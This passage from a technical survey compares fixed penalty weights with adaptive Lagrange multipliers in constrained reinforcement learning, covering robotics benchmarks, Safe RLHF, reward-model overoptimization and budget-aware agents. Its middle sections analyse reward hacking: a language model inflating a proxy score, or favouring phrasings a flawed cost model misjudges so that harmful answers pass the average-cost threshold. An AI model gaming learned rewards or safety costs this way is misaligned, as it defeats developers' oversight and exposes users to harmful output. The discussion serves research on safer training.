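The implied rates for RAPCPO are within four percentage points of those Pan and colleagues report directly. The implied rates for RC-PPO are well above its success rates at equal training, so the costs used here probably come from its longer training runs. If so, RC-PPO eventually succeeds about as often as RAPCPO, but its costs are 50% to 75% higher. Pan and colleagues say that RAPCPO outperforms every baseline on the two noisy tasks, with higher reach rates. By this calculation, however, RESPO succeeded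 at least as often as RAPCPO on all four tasks, although its successful runs had far higher costs.

The costs of successful runs are also hard to compare, because a method that succeeds only from easy starts will have a low average. This may explain part of Saute's good figures. RAPCPO may benefit too, since a required probability of 0.5 allows it to fail from the starts with the highest costs. A fair comparison would use only starts from which both methods succeed.

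The common threshold was stricter for some baselines than for others. RESPO had to meet it on average. CPPO, which here is a different method from the one So and colleagues tested, limits the average cost of the worst runs. Saute applies the limit to every run. Pan and colleagues say that Saute and CPPO become too cautious when every step has a cost, so their low reach rates are weak evidence about CMDPs that limit average cost.

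RAPCPO used a discount factor of γ = 0.999, while the baselines used 0.99. Pan and colleagues also tried the baselines at 0.999 and found that they performed significantly worse. The higher discount factor brings the surrogate closer to the original problem, but it also seems to have made training harder, by enough to outweigh any benefit to the baselines.

This appears to be the only published re-test of RC-PPO, and it comes from a group with a competing algorithm.

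### Fixed and adaptive weights in independent tests

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared fixed weights with adaptive multipliers in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which proposes no new algorithm. They did not test minimum-cost reach-avoid problems. They trained PPO on four navigation tasks and four tasks where a robot must limit its speed, trying 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 with ten runs each. They then picked the best fixed multiplier for each of two cost limits per task and compared it with a basic Lagrange multiplier and a PI controller. The study took 2,480 training runs.

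No method won every combination of task and limit. The count below covers all 16 combinations, and the winner of each is the method with the highest return among those that met the limit on average.

| Method | Wins | Average cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed multiplier | 2 | 7 |
| Basic Lagrange multiplier | 7 | 4 |
| PI controller | 6 | 7 |

In the remaining case, all three methods exceeded the limit. The fixed multiplier did worst even though choosing it took 250 runs per task, compared with ten for each adaptive method at each limit. This supports the argument that adaptive multipliers need less tuning, but many differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On one task with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier's cost averaged 284, with a standard deviation of 428. Spoor and colleagues also tested only one setting of the PI controller.

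The experiments used a technique from Stooke and colleagues that rescales the cost gradient during training to match the size of the reward gradient. This makes multipliers comparable between tasks, but the effective weight on cost is the multiplier times a changing scale. Even with a fixed multiplier, then, the experiments didn't test the fixed weight of the earlier sections, which is constant in the original units.

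The frontiers of return against cost also reveal training errors. For a simulated hopping robot, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The true frontier can't have this shape, because the achievable set is convex and its upper edge can't get steeper as cost rises. At least part of the learned frontier must lie below the true one, unless smoothing the curve created the dip. PPO's frontier in the grid search of So and colleagues may also lie below the true one in places.

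Multipliers also don't transfer well between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 on five tasks. The agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned with no penalty only up to a multiplier of 1 in a simple grid world, 10 in two robot tasks and 30 in two others. A designer who reused the multiplier of 30 in the grid world would lose more than a quarter of the return.

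Adaptive weights don't guarantee safety either. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) cites a four-legged robot that was trained with an adaptive method and still violated its constraints about 300 times per 1,000 episodes.

### Separating the two faults

Ramirez and colleagues distinguish between solving "the right problem poorly" and solving the wrong problem. For policies that always reach the goal, one can split the excess cost of a trained policy in the same way. Let C* be the lowest cost in the original problem, and let $C_{\text{exact}}$ be the undiscounted cost of the surrogate's true best policy. Then

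$$C_{\text{trained}}-C^*=\big(C_{\text{exact}}-C^*\big)+\big(C_{\text{trained}}-C_{\text{exact}}\big).$$

The first bracket is the fault of the formulation and the second is the fault of training. The robotics experiments measure only $C_{\text{trained}}$.

Pendulum is small enough to measure all three, since its state is just an angle and a speed and its action is a single torque. A program could divide these into a fine grid and use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the lowest-cost route to the goal from every cell. It could then solve the weighted sum exactly for a range of weights and discount factors, and the CMDP by linear programming. If the exact weighted-sum solution at γ = 0.99 also produces fast, high-cost swings, the problem is in the formulation, but if it recovers the slow swings that RC-PPO found, the problem is in PPO's training. Repeating the calculation on a finer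 grid would show how much rounding affects the results.

An easier test is to score RC-PPO's policy on a competitor's own objective. On Pendulum, with a bonus of 20, a cost weight of 0.1 and no discounting, RC-PPO would score 20 − 3.5 = 16.5 and PPO 20 − 9.8 = 10.2. RC-PPO's policy would be better at PPO's task than the policy PPO learned. Discounting the bonus could reverse this, because RC-PPO reaches the goal later. If PPO arrives at step 40, RC-PPO would have to arrive after about step 100 to score lower. The discounted returns of both policies could settle the question if So and colleagues published them.

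Neither group tested a baseline that minimises cost subject to reaching the goal, although training one is practical. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes a Lagrangian version of PPO for Pendulum in which a run incurs a cost of 1 if it ends outside the goal. Replacing that method's reward with the negative of energy use would produce the missing baseline. Its threshold would be a tolerable failure rate instead of a number taken from the winning algorithm.

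## Weights and thresholds in training language models

A robot simulator calculates the cost of every action exactly. Developers of language models also want to limit several things at once. Some are easy to count, such as the length of an answer or the number of calls to outside tools, but somebody has to judge harm.

The usual training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the *reward model*, learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The developer then trains the language model to score well. The language model is the policy, and a response is a run. A penalty on *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from a reference model's, limits how much training changes the model. If people give only one overall preference, they decide for themselves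 how much helpfulness to give up for more harmlessness, and the developer never sees what trade-off they chose.

### A threshold that comes from labels

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) has annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first mark a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then rank responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another on 69% of the helpfulness comparisons and 67% of the safety ones, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

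The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train a *cost model* C, which estimates the probability that a response y to a prompt x is harmful as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-C(x,y)}}.$$

A cost of zero therefore means a 50% chance, a cost of 3 about 95%, and a cost of −3 about 5%. This gives the developer a natural limit on the cost of a single response before training begins.

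Dai and colleagues want every response to have a cost of at most zero. They find this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[C(x,y)]\le X.$$

A language model usually gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so training alone could hardly meet the stricter condition. Training took three rounds, with X = 0 in the first and X = −3 in the other two.

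A cost limit of zero is sensible for one response but weak for an average. About half of the responses from the starting model, Alpaca-7B, had costs above zero, and annotators labelled 53% of its responses as harmful. If its costs were spread evenly around zero, their average was near zero and the model almost met the first threshold before any training.

A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the threshold X. Each update changes log λ by αλ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds X, where α is a step size. With α = 0.01, an excess of 2 raises λ by 2% when λ is 1, but by only 0.2% when λ is 0.1. If the average cost stays below X for a long time, λ shrinks, and the penalty is then slow to grow again when the cost exceeds X.

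After three rounds, annotators labelled 2.45% of responses as harmful. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. Its Elo rating, computed from pairwise comparisons, was 364 points higher, which on the usual scale means winning about 89% of comparisons. Not all of this improvement comes from the constraint, because each round also used new labels and, from the second round on, prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

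### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also trained models on the weighted sum R − wC, with w set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They cite Llama 2 as an example of developers adjusting such weights by hand. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adaptive multiplier did.

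The KL penalty makes this result surprising. For a fixed weight w and a KL coefficient β, exactly one policy maximises the penalised sum:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-w\,C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The penalty breaks ties in the same way as the entropy bonus in an earlier section. If some policy meets the threshold with room to spare, the constrained problem with the same KL penalty has this solution too, with w equal to the final multiplier. Some fixed weight would therefore give the same policy as the threshold, provided that training found the best policy in both cases.

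So the experiment mostly shows that the adaptive method trained better, or that the seven weights tried didn't include the right one. GPT-4's judgements may also differ from the learned scores that both methods optimised.

The KL penalty itself may explain some of the failures at high weights. Safe RLHF subtracts half of it from the reward and adds half to the cost, so its total coefficient is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}(1+\lambda).$$

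The difference in KL penalty grows with the multiplier. If the fixed-weight runs kept an ordinary coefficient of β, their KL penalty at a weight of 100 was about 50 times weaker than Safe RLHF's would have been at the same multiplier. At weights of 1 and 2, the difference is small, so it can't explain much of the gap at those weights.

### Where a score stops tracking quality

A learned score stands in for people's judgement, and a model can eventually raise the score without getting better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large "gold" reward model in place of people, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains. The gold model labelled responses, and a smaller *proxy* reward model learned from those labels. Training a language model against the proxy kept raising the proxy's score, but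 the gold score did not keep rising. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem.

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed constrained RLHF, which puts a threshold at the point where the two scores part. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how it applied the method to a single reward model based on a language model, whereas the original work combined several rule-based rewards:

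1. Train a model with PPO to maximise the proxy, without any KL penalty.
2. Plot the proxy's score against the gold score during training, and note the proxy score at which the gold score stops improving.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the most conservative of these scores.
4. Train the final model to stay as close as possible to the starting model, with the chosen score as a constraint that a multiplier enforces.

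The threshold has a clear meaning, but the developer can't know its value in advance. Finding it takes several training runs that continue past the point where training starts to do harm, and a better judge to identify that point. A developer who could use the better judge at every training step would train on it directly. The method therefore makes most sense when people or a larger model can score occasional samples, but not millions of responses.

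With one reward model, setting a threshold on the average score is just a way of choosing the KL coefficient β. The policy that reaches a given average score with the least KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$ for some β, and an ordinary KL penalty with that coefficient gives the same policy. With several reward models, a threshold for each saves more work because the multipliers also determine the models' relative weights.

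### When the cost is learned

Safe RLHF has the same weakness on the cost side, because its threshold applies to the cost model's score rather than actual harm. On test data, the cost model classified 95.6% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the second and third.

A cost model's error rate of one in seven on test data can become much higher after a language model is trained against it. Suppose the language model can phrase a dangerous answer to a prompt in seven ways, and the cost model wrongly gives one of them a cost of −5. Training makes that phrasing more likely and the other six less likely. The average cost can then be well below the threshold while every answer to the prompt is harmful.

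A drop in the learned cost is therefore weak evidence of safety. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports an earlier run of the same kind on Alpaca-7B, in which the cost of responses to provocative prompts fell after training. A fixed cost model measured that fall, so harmful answers that the cost model misses would not show up in the result.

One remedy is to check the trained model by other means. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an introduction to the field, recommends fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Dai and colleagues used fresh human judgements to obtain their figure of 2.45%. They also trained new cost models in each round on responses from the latest model, so annotators could correct errors that the model had begun to exploit. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* argues for using several reward models together, so that the language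 model gains less from the mistakes of any one.

These remedies bring the score closer to labellers' judgements, which can also be wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that labellers may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. They may struggle to tell an expert's dangerous advice from an amateur's harmless guess, and a cost threshold can at best limit the harm they recognise.

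### An average over prompts

A limit on average cost can allow harmful responses even if the cost model is perfect. Suppose that 90% of prompts are ordinary questions, which the model answers at a cost of −6, and 10% ask for something dangerous, which it answers at a cost of 4, meaning the response is about 98% likely to be harmful. The average cost is −5. If the threshold is −3, the policy satisfies the constraint, and the multiplier would fall.

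The average cost also depends on the mix of prompts, just as the right threshold in the two-start example depended on the mix of starts. If half the prompts were dangerous, the same model would have an average cost of −1 and exceed the threshold. Dai and colleagues changed the mix between rounds, so a threshold of −3 didn't require quite the same behaviour in the third round as in the second.

Researchers have kept the average in some later systems. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier rule to models that handle images as well as text, and compares a moving average of the cost model's output with the limit. Other work changes the constraint or the way of meeting it:

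- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and requires it to do so with high probability.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty.
- RAD, a method from 2026, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average.
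- SafeDPO, from 2025, solves the safety-constrained problem by supervised learning, without a reinforcement-learning stage.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which describes RAD and SafeDPO, leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer. A developer who picked a poor threshold could therefore change it without retraining.

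A developer can be 99% sure that the average cost is below −3 even if the model answers every dangerous prompt. A constraint on the distribution of costs helps more, because it can limit how often the cost is high. But if the distribution pools all prompts, the model can meet the constraint and still answer a rare kind of dangerous request. The developer could instead set a separate limit for each kind of prompt, but would have to list the kinds in advance.

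### Limits on requests and time

Limiting tokens and tool calls doesn't require a learned cost model, but somebody has to choose the limit. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (Ma, Yue and colleagues, 2026) sets limits by hand for an agent that searches websites and fills in forms. The agent's policy network reads numerical features of web pages. The paper describes the method with limits of 12 requests per task, an average delay of 600 milliseconds and a failure cost of 3, but its experiments allow 35 requests and a failure cost of 7.

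An agent with no constraints completed 72.3% of tasks. An agent with budget limits and a penalty on the worst failures completed 80.5%, at a 29% lower cost per success. These gains are hard to attribute to the limits. The unconstrained agent made 10 to 12 requests per task, so it was already within both request limits. The agent with budget limits alone had delays of 600 to 700 milliseconds, mostly above the delay limit. The failure penalty also differed between the agents.

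### Ten rewards for keeping to a budget

A developer can train an agent to follow whatever budget the user states, rather than setting one limit in advance. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compare ten rewards for training such agents. They trained Qwen3.5 language models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on two kinds of task. In AppWorld, the agent writes code that operates simulated apps, with a budget of steps, tool calls or tokens. In BabyAI, it moves through a small grid world described in text, with a budget of turns. They trained a separate agent for each kind of budget, and each agent saw its total and remaining budget at every turn.

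Let R be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be the amount it spends divided by the budget. The ten rewards fall into four groups, and the table gives their values for three outcomes.

| Group | Reward | Success at half the budget | Success at 1.5 times the budget | Failure at 1.5 times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Trunc | 1 | run stopped, 0 | run stopped, 0 |
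| Hard limit | Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard limit | Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pressure within the budget | Linear-Cost | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Pressure within the budget | Sigmoid | 0.73 | 0.27 | −0.73 |
| Gradual penalty beyond it | Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Gradual penalty beyond it | Linear-Mag | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Gradual penalty beyond it | Exp-Mag | 1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Learned price | Rate | 1 | 1 − Λ | −Λ |
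| Learned price | Dual | 1 | 0.75 − Λ | −0.25 − Λ |

Λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and each training budget b has its own. Rate and Dual come from a constrained problem that maximises success subject to

$$\Pr(c>1\mid b)\le 0.05\quad\text{for every training budget } b.$$

Separate constraints stop the agent from exceeding tight budgets and offsetting this by staying within generous ones. The agent can still exceed the budget on hard tasks and offset this on easy ones. Lamb and colleagues cap Λ at 1 for Rate and 0.5 for Dual, so that a success over budget never scores lower than a failure within budget. Once a multiplier reaches its cap, the agent may exceed the budget in more than 5% of runs.

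Developers of some released models use related rewards. According to Lamb and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3 use a step penalty like Gate-Neg's to train a separate model for each level of effort, then train one model to imitate them all. Lamb and colleagues also credit the linear penalty to the developers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### Which rewards worked

Lamb and colleagues score an agent by how often it completes a task within the stated budget. The next table shows how often each reward gave the best score at a budget, how often it came within two percentage points of the best, and its average distance from the best, all averaged over eight experiments.

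| Reward | Best | Within 2 points of best | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 10.8% | 38.8% | 2.92 |
| Gate | 12.4% | 39.8% | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | 11.6% | 39.3% | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 20.1% | 36.9% | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | 14.0% | 39.2% | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | 7.8% | 22.9% | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | 16.1% | 26.0% | 6.00 |
| Rate | 3.1% | 26.0% | 7.46 |
| Trunc | 6.6% | 20.5% | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | 3.1% | 6.5% | 14.01 |

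Gate's expected reward equals the success rate within the budget, so maximizing it is the original problem, and most of the other rewards are surrogates for it. At the training budgets, no other reward's optimal policy can have a higher success rate within the budget than Gate's. If Dual really outperforms Gate, it does so by making training easier.

Trunc also has the same expected reward as Gate for every policy, because a run that exceeds the limit earns nothing under either. The gap of about four points between them must therefore come from training. With Gate, the agent finishes its overlong runs and can learn from them, whereas with Trunc it never sees what happens after the limit. This comparison separates the effect of the problem from the effect of training more cleanly than the robotics experiments do.

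Gate-Neg changes the problem itself by giving a reward of −1 for overspending. Suppose an agent near its limit can either stop and fail, or continue with probability p of succeeding within budget and otherwise overspend. Under Gate, the expected reward is p for continuing and zero for stopping, so continuing is always better. Under Gate-Neg, the expected reward for continuing is p − (1 − p), so the agent should continue only if p is above one half. Gate-Neg's agents generally kept to their budgets most reliably, but they completed fewer tasks within budget than Gate's did. A user who can't cut the agent off may prefer this tradeoff.

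Linear-Mag's weight on overspending seems too low. It subtracts at most 0.5, so a success at three times the budget still earns 0.5, while a failure within the budget earns nothing.

Rate has a different weakness. The training algorithm makes eight attempts at a task with the same budget and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight go over budget, Rate subtracts the same penalty from each, which has no effect on training. Dual also subtracts an amount that depends on how far each attempt went over, so it can still favour the one that went over by the least.

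### Budgets the agent had not seen

For AppWorld, Lamb and colleagues set six training budgets for each model and resource, based on how much of that resource an agent trained without a budget reward had used. They trained the larger model on step budgets from 10 to 29 and tested it on budgets from 4 to 36, including many it had not trained on. Agents trained with the better rewards still outperformed the untrained model and the agent trained on task success alone, both between the training budgets and outside their range. The same was true for tool-call budgets. They tested token budgets only within the training range, and BabyAI only at its training budgets.

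Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made more tool calls per step when the budget was smaller. A step can contain several calls, and these agents made about 1.9 per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained only on task success made about one call per step at any budget. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model was told its budget but completed only 37% of tasks within 36 steps, so telling a model its budget was not enough by itself.

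Without further training, the gains also carried over to AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps and to ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant tasks. Lamb and colleagues kept the same coding interface for ASTRA, so the agents faced new tasks but did not have to learn a new way of acting.

The ranking near the top of the table is uncertain because most results come from one training run per reward. When Lamb and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds for two of the rewards, Linear-Mag's scores varied by about ten points at intermediate budgets and Sigmoid-Gate's by a few points. The 0.4-point difference between Dual and Gate is much smaller than either variation. None of the rewards made agents keep to every budget, so a user with a strict limit still has to stop the agent at that limit.
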